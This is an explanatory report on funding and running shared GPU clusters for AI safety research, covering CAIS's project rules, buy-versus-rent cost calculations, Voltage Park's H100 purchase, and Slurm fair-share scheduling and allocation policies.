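Staff at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) approve every project on its cluster and can suspend people who use it for unapproved work. The center's *New Project Approval Form* excludes work that improves a model's general capabilities, such as reasoning, and work that makes models safer only by making them more capable. CAIS especially wants studies of adversarial robustness (how well a model resists attempts to trick it) and transparency.

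This rule reflects a position CAIS defends in its own research. In a 2024 paper on "safetywashing," CAIS researchers argued that scores on many safety benchmarks mostly rise and fall with general capability, which means that much supposed safety work doesn't measure anything separate from capability. A researcher who thinks models become easier to supervise as their reasoning improves would disagree, and would have trouble getting GPU time from CAIS.

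The rule makes sense because a safety donor doesn't want to pay for research that mainly makes AI more powerful. Cash funders make similar judgments, but a team that one foundation rejects can apply to several others, while few nonprofits offer free linked GPUs. The operator may also favor its own work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, is an author of several papers on the cluster's list, so CAIS allocates GPUs that its own researchers also want. A funder could reduce both problems by reserving part of the cluster for projects that an outside panel picks.

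If a shared cluster relies on one funder and that funder withdraws, all of the users can lose their GPUs on the same day. When a foundation stops funding separate labs, their grants usually end at different times, and each lab can look for its own replacement. CAIS avoided such a loss after 2023, but a smaller nonprofit with one donor might not.

Other funders can help by paying for part of a cluster before its main donor leaves. They are more likely to do this if the operator reports the cluster's costs separately, which general support grants don't require.

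### Setting up a cluster

1. Survey the demand. The funder asks each likely user for total GPU-hours, the most GPUs they need at one time, the largest model they will use, and their dates. Suppose the answers add up to ten of the smaller fine-tuning studies, five of the smaller interpretability studies and five of the larger fine-tuning studies in a year. That is 85,500 H100-hours, or 61% of what two eight-GPU servers can supply. But the five larger studies could tie up both servers for as much as 176 days, during which nobody else could work. A third server would solve this, but the researchers would then use only 41% of the hours. If the survey gives a result like this, the funder should look for a larger cluster to join.

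2. Sign the hardware contract. It should fix the type and number of GPUs, the speed of the links between servers, the price at renewal and how quickly the seller must replace a broken server. A right to switch to newer chips partway through is worth asking for. A nonprofit that wants to own its hardware also needs somewhere to put it, and 32 H100 servers can draw up to 326 kilowatts before cooling.

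3. Hire engineers before the machines arrive. A cluster needs someone to install the software, manage accounts, fix failures and keep users' files private. One person can do this for a while, but the cluster will be in trouble whenever that person is ill or leaves. Two engineers at $150,000 each would cost $300,000 a year, compared with about $505,000 to rent the three servers in the example at April 2026 contract prices. CAIS could have paid the same two people with 11% of its 2023 cluster spending.

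4. Plan the storage at the same time as the GPUs. CAIS's experience suggests setting quotas on the first day, keeping one shared copy of common models and datasets, and checking whether the servers' own disks can do the job before paying for separate storage. The engineers should also test the file system with 30 or more people reading small files at once, since a test with one large file wouldn't have revealed CAIS's problem.

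5. Organize user support. This includes written instructions with examples that people can copy, a channel for questions and a target for how quickly staff reply. CAIS, for instance, typically handles requests for new shared models within 24 hours. It also needs rules for sharing out GPU time, which are easier to agree on before the cluster is full.

6. Set an end date. The operator should tell users when the funding or the hardware contract runs out, and stop accepting projects that would go past that date. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy best known for funding biomedical research, limited projects on its own cluster to one year in a 2025 call that Longterm Wiki reproduces. With that limit, a cluster whose contract ends in December 2027 could accept full-length projects until December 2026 and shorter ones after that. Users also need time and money to move their files. At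 the 9 cents a gigabyte that some large clouds charge to take data out, emptying a full 870-terabyte file system would cost about $78,000.

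## Buying GPUs or renting them: the break-even calculation

A nonprofit that buys 64 H100s and runs them for four years pays roughly $1.80 to $2.20 for every GPU-hour the machines can supply. Renting an eight-GPU server on demand from Lambda costs $3.99 per GPU-hour, so buying is cheaper if researchers keep the machines busy more than about half the time. One-year rental contracts cost less than on-demand servers, at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 five months later. Whether buying is cheaper than a one-year contract depends mostly on how rents change after the purchase.

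### The formula

An owned cluster costs money in four main ways: depreciation (the yearly loss in the hardware's value), power and hosting, repairs, and staff.

yearly cost = (purchase price − resale value) ÷ years of life + power and hosting + repairs + staff

cost per available hour = yearly cost ÷ (number of GPUs × 8,760)

cost per used hour = cost per available hour ÷ allocation rate

A year has 8,760 hours, so 64 GPUs can supply 560,640 GPU-hours a year. The allocation rate is the share of those hours that the operator assigns to jobs. An owner pays for the idle hours too, so at an allocation rate of 50% the cost per allocated hour is twice the cost per available hour.

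University computing centers use nearly the same calculation. *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research* (Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) adds up acquisition, maintenance, administrators' salaries, power and space. It doesn't subtract resale value, which makes owning look slightly too expensive if the old machines can be sold.

The break-even utilization is the allocation rate above which an owned GPU-hour costs less than a rented one. It equals the owned GPU's cost per available hour divided by the hourly rental price.

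### 64 H100s at two hardware prices

The table assumes that the nonprofit sells the machines after four years for 20% of what it paid.

| | 2023 server price | 2026 server price |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $2,400,000 | $3,350,000 |
| Depreciation per year | $480,000 | $670,000 |
| Power and hosting | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Repairs (5% of purchase price) | $120,000 | $167,500 |
| One engineer | $220,000 | $220,000 |
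| Yearly cost | $1,000,000 | $1,237,500 |
| Cost per available hour | $1.78 | $2.21 |

**Purchase price.** The first column uses $300,000 per eight-GPU server, the low end of the range that Pascal gave during the shortage, and excludes the network between servers. The second is based on GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026), which puts eight complete servers at $2.8 million to $3.6 million. Switches, cables and installation add $80,000 to $230,000. The column takes the middle of both ranges, which comes to about $52,000 per GPU. The industry blog Hashrate Index gives roughly $50,000 per GPU for a new 1,000-GPU cluster, including a share of the building, so a small buyer seems to pay more per GPU even before building costs.

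Quotes for the chips alone are much lower. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists single H100 cards at $25,000 to $35,000. Eight cards at $35,000 each cost $280,000, which is $70,000 to $170,000 less than GMI's price for a working server.

**Power and hosting.** The estimate of $180,000 a year is about $120,000 for electricity plus $60,000 for rack space. Eight servers draw up to 82 kilowatts, and SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that most data centers that rent out space use about 40% more electricity than their computers do, partly for cooling. The electricity figure assumes a price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. GMI gives a price of $500 to $2,000 per rack per month, or $24,000 to $96,000 a year for four racks. The total is probably slightly too high because servers don't run at full power all the time.

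The 5% allowance for repairs is an assumption and may be too low. GMI puts maintenance and replacement at 10–15% of the hardware cost every year. At 10%, the cost per available hour rises to $2.00 in the first column and $2.51 in the second. GMI rents out GPUs and benefits if owning looks expensive, but a nonprofit should still get a quote for a service contract before relying on 5%.

The $220,000 for staff covers the $150,000 salary used earlier, plus benefits and someone to fill in when the engineer is away. GMI's range for data center staff is $100,000 to $150,000 a person.

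At the 2023 price, the last three items come to $520,000 a year, or $2.08 million over four years. A donor who pays only the $2.4 million for the hardware leaves the nonprofit to raise almost as much again.

### Against on-demand rental

The break-even utilization depends heavily on which rental the cluster replaces.

| Rental | Price per GPU-hour | Break-even at $1.78 | Break-even at $2.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
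| Vast.ai, plug-in H100 | $2.37 | 75% | 93% |
| Lambda, one eight-GPU server | $3.99 | 45% | 55% |
| Lambda, linked servers | $5.54 | 32% | 40% |
| AWS, eight-GPU server, prepaid block | $5.97 | 30% | 37% |

*AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on a research chatbot that runs on a single H100, gives a similar spread from price pages checked in September 2026, with rentals at about $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist clouds and $7 to $11 from the largest ones. A nonprofit whose own GPUs cost $1.78 an hour would have to keep them busy 89% of the time to break even against a rental price of $2, and 16% of the time against $11.

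An owned cluster therefore makes most sense for experiments that need linked servers, and little sense for single-GPU jobs, which researchers can run on the cheapest marketplaces.

To reach 55% utilization, researchers would have to use about 310,000 GPU-hours a year, equivalent to 23 studies the size of the larger fine-tuning example. GMI claims that buyers average only 30–50%. At 40%, each GPU-hour used on the 2026 hardware would cost $5.52, more than Lambda charges for a single server and about the same as it charges for linked servers.

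A funder that is unsure about demand can buy fewer servers and rent the rest as needed. Once it has hired the engineer, each extra server costs only $1.39 per available GPU-hour at the 2023 price, so it breaks even at an allocation rate of 35%. Suppose the first four servers would be busy 90% of the time and the last four 30%. Renting the hours that the last four would have supplied costs about $54,000 a year less than owning them, even though the average across all eight is a safe-looking 60%.

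### Against a one-year contract

A customer with a one-year contract pays for idle hours, as an owner does, so the allocation rate doesn't affect the comparison. At $1.78 per available hour, the owner pays 5% more than the October 2025 contract price and 24% less than the March 2026 price. By May 2026 the contract price had risen further, to about $2.65, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, which cites SemiAnalysis.

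However, a funder deciding in 2026 would have to pay 2026 prices for the hardware. At $2.21 per available hour, it would still pay 17% less than the May contract price, saving about $248,000 a year on 64 GPUs.

The real saving may be larger, because the calculation counts the engineer's full cost under owning and none of it under renting. A shared cluster on rented servers also needs someone to manage accounts and help users. If half of the engineer's work would be needed either way, the extra cost of owning falls to $2.01 per hour.

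Suppose a nonprofit ordered 64 H100s during the shortage in mid-2023, at $300,000 per server, and received them a year later. A renter who signed a new one-year contract in each of the next three summers would have paid about $2.35, then $1.95, then $2.65 per GPU-hour, an average of $2.32. The owner would have paid $1.78 and saved about $300,000 a year. Even at the top of Pascal's price range, $380,000 per server, the owner's cost would have been $2.07. However, the fourth year of ownership has yet to happen, and the renter could have started a year earlier, which might have mattered more to the researchers than the savings.

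### Why universities and cloud companies disagree

Snapp-Childs and colleagues divide what the work would cost on a commercial cloud by what it costs on the university's own machines. A result above 1 means owning is cheaper. They cite a 2018 study in which outsourcing would have cost a university three times as much as running its own supercomputer, and they argue that owning is still cheaper for this kind of work.

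The 64-GPU example gives almost the same result with the same kind of comparison, since AWS's $5.97 divided by $1.78 is 3.3. The ratio falls to 1.5 with the May 2026 contract price and to 0.95 with the October 2025 one, which slightly favors renting. Much of the universities' advantage could therefore come from comparing themselves with AWS, one of the more expensive sellers. Snapp-Childs and her colleagues also work in or with university computing centers, so they have an interest in the result. But they are right to compare against reserved rental, because cheap spot machines don't do the same job as a cluster.

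Cloud companies make the opposite error. GMI Cloud concludes that renting is 60–75% cheaper even for a company that runs GPUs around the clock and uses 10,000 GPU-hours a month. That workload would keep 14 GPUs busy, but GMI compares it with buying 32. Spheron puts the break-even at roughly 60% use over several years, which is close to the 55% in the table. But at Spheron's rental price of $2.39, the break-even for the 2026 cluster would be 92%.

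### How staff costs change with size

The next table uses the 2023 hardware price and scales everything except staff in proportion to the number of GPUs. The break-even is against Lambda's price of $3.99.

| GPUs | Engineers | Yearly cost | Staff cost per available hour | Total per available hour | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | $317,500 | $3.14 | $4.53 | never |
| 8 | ¼ | $152,500 | $0.78 | $2.18 | 55% |
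| 64 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $0.39 | $1.78 | 45% |
| 512 | 3 | $6,900,000 | $0.15 | $1.54 | 39% |

Hiring a dedicated engineer for one server isn't worthwhile. With a quarter of an engineer's time instead, the server costs about half as much in total and becomes a reasonable purchase, so single servers suit university departments that already have technical staff. Snapp-Childs and colleagues accept that an institution too small to hire and keep such staff may be better off with desktop computers and the cloud.

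They also warn that outsourcing can hide staff costs. If a university cuts its computing staff and sends researchers to a cloud company, graduate students often end up doing the work, more slowly because nobody trained them for it. The "quarter of an engineer" figure hides a similar cost if the work actually falls to a PhD student who loses a day or more each week to broken drivers.

Going from 64 to 512 GPUs lowers the cost per GPU-hour by only 14% and raises the hardware bill to $19.2 million. The figure of three engineers is a guess, and the network for 512 GPUs costs more per GPU than the one for 64, so the saving is probably smaller. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that even a weak operator who borrowed at 13% interest could run an H100 for $1.525 an hour.

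Hiring a second engineer to cover for the first raises the cost of 64 GPUs from $1.78 to $2.18 per GPU-hour. Most small nonprofits will need a second engineer, so their break-even utilization is closer to 55% than 45%.

### How long the hardware lasts and what it sells for

| Assumption changed | 2023 server price | 2026 server price |
|---|---|---|
| None (four years, 20% resale) | $1.78 | $2.21 |
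| Sold after three years for 20% | $2.07 | $2.61 |
| Kept for six years, no resale value | $1.64 | $2.01 |
| Sold after four years for 40% | $1.57 | $1.91 |
| Kept for four years, no resale value | $2.00 | $2.51 |

Most of the evidence on resale prices is for the A100, which is two years older than the H100. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) lists new 40 GB cards at $10,000 to $12,000 and refurbished ones at about $7,800, while a Reddit commenter said used cards went for $2,000 to $4,000. The reseller PC Server & Parts often sees used 80 GB cards at $8,000 to $12,000. Laurent cautions that such figures are asking prices or indicative ranges, so sellers may have accepted less.

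The example's 20% resale value is $7,500 per GPU in the 2023 column, including a share of the server, which is plausible next to these prices. In the 2026 column it is $10,500, which looks optimistic. A nonprofit that buys H100s in late 2026 and sells them after four years will be selling an eight-year-old design, while the A100 was six years old when sellers asked those prices. If the machines sell for only $3,000 per GPU, the 2026 cluster costs $2.42 per hour.

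Selling used GPUs has become a little easier. In July 2026, Compute Exchange, a marketplace for GPU capacity, started matching buyers with suppliers of used H100s and A100s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains how an old chip can become worthless. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a data center already using all its available power can earn more by replacing its old chips. If the electricity and cooling for an H100 cost more than anyone will pay for its output, its value approaches zero, even if it still has value on the owner's books.

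This had not happened to the H100 by 2026. Power and hosting in the example come to $0.32 per available hour, while customers paid eight times that on a one-year contract. In 2025, financial analysts expected rents to collapse, so they criticized cloud companies for spreading the cost of their GPUs over six years. By the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, some of them until 2028.

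A small nonprofit is also less likely to run out of power than a large cloud company, so it can keep old machines for longer. Once it has bought the cluster, the purchase price no longer affects whether to keep it. Staff, hosting and repairs cost $0.93 per available hour, so it should keep the machines for another year unless it can rent equivalent ones for less than that plus the resale value it would lose by waiting.

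Buying used GPUs saves less than it first appears, because older chips are slower. At $10,000 each, 64 used A100s cost $640,000, not counting servers. Written off over three years, with the same engineer and hosting, and repairs at 5%, each A100 costs about $1.15 per available hour. But an A100 has a third of the H100's peak speed, so matching one hour of H100 computation costs about $3.45. Used A100s are a good buy mainly for researchers who need the memory and can wait longer for results.

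### What if rents fall?

Most of an owner's costs are fixed on the day of purchase, while a renter gets a new price every year. The table compares owning 64 H100s at the 2026 hardware price with renting them on a series of one-year contracts, starting at $2.65. It pairs lower rents with lower resale values.

| Rents | Resale after four years | Cost of owning | Cost of renting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
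| Stay flat | 40% | $4.3M | $5.9M | owning saves $1.7M |
| Fall 10% a year | 20% | $5.0M | $5.1M | owning saves $0.2M |
| Fall 20% a year | nothing | $5.6M | $4.4M | renting saves $1.2M |

With resale held at 20%, the two options cost the same if rents fall by about 12% a year.

One-year GPU contract prices fell by about 20% a year from early 2023 to October 2025, which would favor renting. If the period runs to May 2026 instead, they fell by only about 4% a year, which would favor owning. Because the rate depends so much on the end date, nobody can use it to predict the next four years with confidence.

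A funder should therefore treat a purchase as a bet on future rental prices, on which it could gain or lose more than $1 million. If it has no strong view on those prices, it can buy only as many GPUs as it is sure its grantees will need. For example, a foundation whose grantees will certainly need 32 H100s for four years can buy those, then rent more when GPUs are cheap.

### What the formula leaves out

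According to GMI Cloud, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro take four to eight months to deliver, and large orders direct from NVIDIA take six to twelve. During the wait, grantees have no machines and the chips get closer to being out of date. If a six-month wait cuts the cluster's useful life to three and a half years, the 2026 cost rises from $2.21 to $2.38 per hour.

If a university provides the machine room and electricity, the grant's cost of owning GPUs drops to $1.89 per hour. Equipment is also normally exempt from overhead, while a 55% overhead rate raises the price of a $2.65 rental contract to $4.11. To a professor, owning would then appear to cost less than half as much as renting. The true difference is much smaller, because the university still pays the $180,000 a year for power and space. A funder should ask for written confirmation that the university will keep paying,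 since a new dean or a budget cut could end the arrangement in the second year.

A buyer pays the full $3.35 million at the start, while a renter might pay 25% of one year's rent, or about $370,000, in advance. On average, the buyer has about $2 million tied up over the four years. If that money could have earned 5% elsewhere, this adds $0.18 per hour to the cost of owning. At 13%, the interest rate in the SemiAnalysis estimate, it adds $0.47, which makes owning slightly more expensive than the contract. A foundation with a large endowment might use the lower rate. A funder that thinks safety grants will do much more good this year than in 2030 should use a high one.

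**Owning GPUs protects against price rises.** For a renter with 64 GPUs, the rise from $1.70 to $2.65 per GPU-hour added about $530,000 a year. An owner paid nothing extra and kept its machines in March 2026, when many renters couldn't find any. A three-year rental contract gives most of the same protection without a machine room, but leaves the customer with no GPUs to sell at the end. According to SemiAnalysis, by spring 2026 sellers could demand larger advance payments and choose when contracts started. A funder that wants a long contract is therefore better off looking for one when GPUs are plentiful.

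Owned GPUs are less flexible than rented ones. The owner of 64 H100s can't use 128 for a week before a deadline, or swap them for newer chips after a year. If grantees move to models that need more memory per server, an owned cluster may sit idle even though it still works.

### Voltage Park: a $500 million purchase

The largest purchase of GPUs by a charity-backed organization happened during the 2023 shortage, when the cloud company Voltage Park bought 24,000 H100s for about $500 million (Cherney and Tong, 2023, *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips*, Reuters). The Navigation Fund, a nonprofit that Jed McCaleb had funded with money he made in cryptocurrency, owned all of Voltage Park and was to receive any profit. McCaleb did not run either organization or sit on their boards.

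The $500 million works out at about $21,000 per chip, far below what a small buyer paid for a complete server, but it may not have included the rest of the hardware. Voltage Park planned clusters in Texas, Virginia and Washington, with all the chips running by about February 2024. *More Cloud GPUs on the Way* reports that the company announced a price of $1.89 per GPU-hour for start-ups and researchers, when CoreWeave's prices started at $4.76.

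At $1.89 per GPU-hour, the 24,000 GPUs would have brought in about $397 million a year if customers had rented them around the clock. The company also had to pay for power, buildings and staff, and one-year contract prices fell to $1.70 by October 2025. A buyer of that size that expected the 2023 market to last would have struggled for two years.

Voltage Park still grew, and in January 2026 it merged with Lightning AI, which makes software for building AI models. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Voltage Park, put the combined company's value at over $2.5 billion. Lightning AI said in its merger announcement that the two businesses' annualized revenue had grown from $18 million in 2024 to over $500 million. By July, the combined company, which kept the Lightning name, was operating more than 36,000 GPUs in six US data centers (Lightning AI, 2026).

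Voltage Park has probably been a good investment for the Navigation Fund. ChainCatcher's *Lightning AI merges with Voltage Park* (2026), which relays a Forbes report, says the fund set up Voltage Park with a $900 million grant and keeps a significant stake in the merged company. The article doesn't give the size of the stake, so it's impossible to calculate the return. The merged company's revenue and valuation also include Lightning's own business.

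The benefit to safety research is harder to find. The fund does support the field. EA Forum's *The Navigation Fund* cites a 2023 notice that the fund was hiring someone to lead $20 million a year of AI safety grants, although the same page describes the $20 million as covering several causes. Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund* reports that it gave $35.1 million in 2024 and had assets of $1.3 billion. The chips alone cost as much as 14 years of grants at that rate. Voltage Park sold compute to start-ups and researchers in general, and the merged company describes its customers as developers, start-ups and large enterprises.

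Setting aside 5 percent of Voltage Park's original 24,000 H100s would have provided 1,200 GPUs, almost five times as many as the Center for AI Safety's cluster had at its largest. At $1.89 per GPU-hour, giving away that time would have cost Voltage Park about $20 million a year in lost revenue, the same amount the Navigation Fund planned to give in grants. A foundation that invests in a GPU company could write a share like this into the founding agreement, along with a rule that the commitment survives a merger.

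## Deciding who gets GPU time on a shared cluster

The operator of a shared cluster decides which projects to admit and, separately, whose job runs next. People read proposals and make admission decisions a few times a year. A scheduling program makes nearly all the decisions about job order, around the clock, using settings the operator chose. An admitted team may still wait two weeks for its job to start.

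### Getting a project admitted

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) publishes detailed rules for both decisions. Once CAIS staff approve a project, the lead researcher can add up to four collaborators and needs permission for more. The project has no cap on GPUs or GPU-hours.

CAIS grants access for a limited time. It reviews projects in early February, June and October, just after the paper deadlines of three large machine learning conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR). A new project can ask for access until the next review or the one after, so a team that starts right after a review gets four or eight months. The median project in Hao's survey would take about one review period.

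The lead researcher must report progress at each review to keep access. A team that wants to stay longer must reapply, and CAIS considers the new proposal and what the team has already produced on the cluster. This removes stalled projects, but it is hard on a team whose careful experiment found nothing.

Trainees and other early-career researchers usually get limited access, which covers the "single" and "interactive" parts of the cluster but not the main queue. They can learn there without holding up larger projects.

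Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, opens its cluster to its own faculty, fellows and students, and considers outside collaborators with a faculty sponsor case by case. Stanford's Marlowe cluster has 248 H100s and serves more than 190 research groups, according to Stanford's *Marlowe Enables Next-Gen AI and Data-Driven Discovery at Scale*. A faculty member has to sponsor each account. CAIS, as described earlier, has narrowed new outside access to Schmidt Sciences grantees. An independent safety researcher with neither a faculty sponsor nor a Schmidt Sciences grant has no obvious way into any of the three clusters.

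Marlowe's staff also review applications for medium and large projects. Stanford asks about the team's experience with GPU clusters, whether its software is ready, and why it can't use a lab machine, a commercial cloud or the university's general cluster. The last question is worth copying, because a safety cluster shouldn't use its linked servers for single-GPU work that a small cash grant could cover. Asking about experience favors applicants who already have access to GPUs.

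### What counts as safety research

CAIS's ban on capability work takes judgment to apply because CAIS defines general capabilities broadly, including accuracy on typical tasks, decision-making and reasoning.

Some cases are easy to judge. One study that CAIS supported built a lie detector that asks a model unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. The detector doesn't make the model better at ordinary tasks, unlike a training method that raises its math scores.

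Other cases are harder to judge. CAIS also supported a paper showing that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" doesn't learn that B is A. One reviewer could accept this project because it exposes a surprising failure in how models generalize. Another could reject it because fixing the flaw would make models more capable.

One good test is whether a larger model would score better on the project's main measure without any safety method. If so, the project may only be measuring capability. Applicants can check this before applying by running 2,000 prompts once on each of five models of different sizes, which would cost about $50 at the API price assumed earlier.

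Thinking Machines, an AI company, judges proposals for its *Safety Research Grants* on construct validity (how well a metric captures what it is meant to measure), relevance to model safety, and the team's chance of success. A cluster operator could have two reviewers separately score proposals on the same criteria. If the reviewers often disagree about relevance, the operator's definition of safety is probably too vague for applicants to follow.

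An operator can give a borderline project a small allowance, say 500 GPU-hours, and make a final decision at the next review. Starting with a small allowance matters more on a cluster without caps, where a misjudged project could use a lot of GPU time before anyone looks at it again.

### How Slurm orders the queue

All three clusters use Slurm, the program that queues jobs and starts them when GPUs become free. A researcher submits a job with the number of GPUs it needs and a time limit. Slurm then gives the job a score and generally starts the highest-scoring job that it can. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, from the company that develops Slurm, gives the score as a weighted sum:

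priority = (weight × fair share) + (weight × waiting time) + (weight × job size) + other factors

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the operator chooses its weight. In SchedMD's sample settings, fair share has a weight of 10,000, and waiting time and job size have 1,000 each.

Fair share compares what a project has used recently with what it is entitled to. The classic formula, from SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm*, is:

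fair-share factor = 2^−(usage share ÷ entitled share)

Suppose three projects are each entitled to a third of a cluster but have used 60%, 30% and 10% of the recent GPU time.

| Project | Usage share | Usage ÷ entitlement | Fair-share factor | Points at a weight of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.8 | 0.29 | 2,870 |
| B | 30% | 0.9 | 0.54 | 5,360 |
| C | 10% | 0.3 | 0.81 | 8,120 |

A project that has used exactly its share gets 0.5. If all three submit identical jobs, C's job goes first and A's goes last. Waiting barely helps A, because a job can gain at most 1,000 points for waiting, which it reaches after two weeks under the sample settings. A's job would then have 3,870 points, still fewer than a new job from B. A's jobs can still run whenever the others leave GPUs free.

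Slurm gradually reduces the weight of past use. The operator sets a half-life, after which each GPU-hour counts half as much. If A stops for one half-life while B and C evenly split the cluster and total use stays the same, the usage shares become 30%, 40% and 30%. A then has the same priority as C and higher priority than B.

The half-life applied to past usage matters as much as the weights. With Slurm's default of 7 days, GPU time from four weeks ago counts for only a sixteenth as much as current use, so a team that takes over the cluster for a week soon regains its priority. With a half-life of 60 days, the same use still counts for 72%. Harvard's policy is closer to the second. It promises each group its share of the cluster as an average over several months, according to the Kempner Institute's *Governance & Fairshare*.

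An operator also has to configure Slurm to count GPU use. By default it counts only processor time, so a job using eight GPUs and eight processor cores would count the same as a job using eight cores and no GPUs. Arias's *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model* explains that New York's Empire AI counts each GPU as 12 processor cores on its first system.

#### The newer default

Since 2019 Slurm has used a different method, Fair Tree, by default. It divides each project's entitled share by its share of usage, so a ratio above 1 means that the project has used less than its entitled share (SchedMD, *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*). In the example, the ratios are 0.56 for A, 1.11 for B and 3.33 for C. Slurm then ranks the users and converts the ranks into fair-share factors. With one user per project, the factors are 1 for C, 0.67 for B and 0.33 for A.

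Fair Tree ranks the projects in the same order as before, but the size of the differences in their usage no longer matters. If the three projects had used 34%, 33.5% and 32.5%, the classic factors would all be close to 0.5, and a few days' wait could change the order. Fair Tree would still give 0.33, 0.67 and 1. With the sample weights, each step between those factors is worth more than 3,000 points, so a trivial difference in usage would outweigh two weeks of waiting. SchedMD therefore advises operators to rethink the weights and says the fair-share weight can be as low as one or two times the number of users.

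Fair Tree compares labs before it compares the people in them, so every member of a lab that has used less than its share ranks above every member of one that has used more. Under both methods, a student's priority falls when colleagues use the cluster. In SchedMD's example of the classic formula, a user who has never run a job gets a fair-share factor of 0.125 because others in the same accounts have used the machine heavily, while another user who has consumed a quarter of the machine gets 0.5.

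### How small jobs starve a large one

CAIS says its queue gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. Slurm's job-size setting can favor either large or small jobs and favors large ones by default, so the operator probably chose this policy. It lets many researchers keep working, but large jobs can wait a very long time.

A single-GPU job can take any GPU that opens up, but a job on two full servers needs all 16 GPUs at the same moment. If 10% of the 256 GPUs that CAIS originally had were free and scattered at random, the chance that all eight on a particular server were free would be one in 100 million.

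Slurm estimates when enough servers will be free for the job at the top of the queue. Until then, it runs smaller jobs on the idle servers only if they will finish in time. This is called backfilling. In an example from the University of Kentucky's *Scheduling Policies*, a job that needs 32 servers has to wait a week, and Slurm runs a later job on 4 servers because it will finish within that week. NSC's *Scheduling policy and limits*, for a Swedish AI cluster, says that jobs shorter than a few hours have a good chance of starting this way.

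Backfilling has two weaknesses. On the Swedish cluster, it protects only the start time of the highest-priority job, so a large job with a low priority score gets no protection until it reaches the top of the queue. It also depends on users setting sensible time limits, which few users in Sheinberg's study did.

CAIS's 48-hour limit on jobs helps here, because once Slurm starts gathering servers for a large job, no running job can hold one for more than two days. The limit causes little trouble for the larger fine-tuning study described earlier, where each run would take about 15 hours on 16 A100s. But training the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model from scratch would take 69 days on four H100s. That means at least 35 jobs, each saving its progress for the next, which would then wait in the queue. CAIS staff can approve longer runs.

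Some operators give large jobs extra priority so that those jobs get the servers they need sooner. NREL's *Job Priorities on Kestrel* describes this practice at a US government energy laboratory. Small jobs wait longer as a result.

#### Reserved blocks

A third option is to set aside part of the cluster for a fixed period. In September 2026, Stanford scheduled a week in which one professor's team could use up to 24 of the Marlowe cluster's 31 servers (77%) to train a model of living cells. Those servers have 192 H100s, which provide about 32,000 GPU-hours in a week. The other research groups got six days' notice and shared the remaining 56 GPUs.

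A Harvard committee decides on requests to reserve GPUs. Under its guidelines, the Kempner Institute may pause reservations or schedule them outside the two weeks before a major conference deadline, when demand for GPUs is high. A project must also need more compute than Harvard's other facilities can offer.

A reservation wastes a lot of GPU time if the team's code breaks on the first day. According to Texas A&M's *Running Jobs*, a team has to show that its code can use 40 GPUs efficiently before it can run jobs on up to 240. The operators of a safety cluster could similarly require a successful two-server test before reserving four servers for a week.

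### Caps and hoarding

Fair share lowers a team's priority for every GPU-hour it reserves, which should discourage hoarding. Center for AI Safety staff warn users about this penalty in their guide and ask them to request as few GPUs as a job can run on efficiently. But the penalty shrinks as use grows. Under the classic formula with a weight of 10,000, a team that goes from no use to its exact share loses 5,000 points, while a team that goes from four times its share to five times loses about 310. The heaviest user has almost no priority left to lose, and the longer the queue gets, the more sense it makes to keep a GPU rather than release it.

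Harvard's Kempner Institute therefore adds hard caps. Its *Cluster Usage Policies* limit each user to 16 GPUs at once and each lab to 96, while undergraduates share 4. Sixteen H100s are just enough for the larger fine-tuning study. Jobs can run for up to two days. Researchers who want more can use a separate queue without caps, but higher-priority work may interrupt their jobs.

If people "monopolize cluster resources", the same policy lets the institute cancel their jobs without notice, cut their fair share or remove their access. It doesn't define monopolizing, so users can't be sure what counts. DICC, at the University of Malaya, has a clearer, numerical rule and may cancel any job that uses less than 10% of its resources for a third of its time limit. Someone who reserved eight GPUs for 48 hours and left them idle could lose them after 16 hours, having wasted 128 GPU-hours.

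### Fixed budgets

Fair share determines a team's place in the queue but doesn't guarantee it a set number of hours. With a fixed budget, such as the UK's awards of up to 10,000 GPU-hours, a team has a total to plan around.

Stanford's Marlowe cluster allocates GPU time using both a budget and a price. Each new research group gets 5,000 free GPU-hours in its first cycle. Those hours would cost about $20,000 at Lambda's list price and would be enough to run the smaller fine-tuning study three times. From September 2026, Stanford charges $0.30 per GPU-hour for medium and large projects and $0.25 for basic jobs, which the scheduler can interrupt. The larger fine-tuning study would use up the free hours and then cost $2,550. A group that joins before its experiment is ready may waste the free hours.

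Equal shares work badly when projects need very different amounts of GPU time. If an operator divides time on 24 H100s equally among 20 projects, each gets 876 GPU-hours a month. At that rate, the smaller fine-tuning study would finish in under two months, and the larger one would take more than 15.

Teams also tend to use their hours late in the month, because research runs behind schedule and unused hours expire. If many teams wait until the last week, they all queue at once. If they use their hours early, machines sit idle while researchers with none left wait for the reset. For this reason, SchedMD advises most operators to gradually discount past usage instead of resetting it.

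### Prices and auctions

An operator can let users get faster service by using up more of their fair share. On one cluster, the University of Chicago's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy* counts interactive sessions, in which a person works at the terminal, against a user's fair share at eight times the normal rate. These sessions go to the front of the queue and can interrupt ordinary jobs, but each user gets only one at a time, for up to four hours. A four-hour session on one GPU therefore lowers a user's priority as much as 32 hours of ordinary work. UC Irvine's *Slurm workload manager* describes a milder version, in which jobs that jump the queue count double.

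These prices let researchers decide for themselves what is urgent. They do little to restrain a team already far over its share, for the same reason that fair share doesn't stop hoarding.

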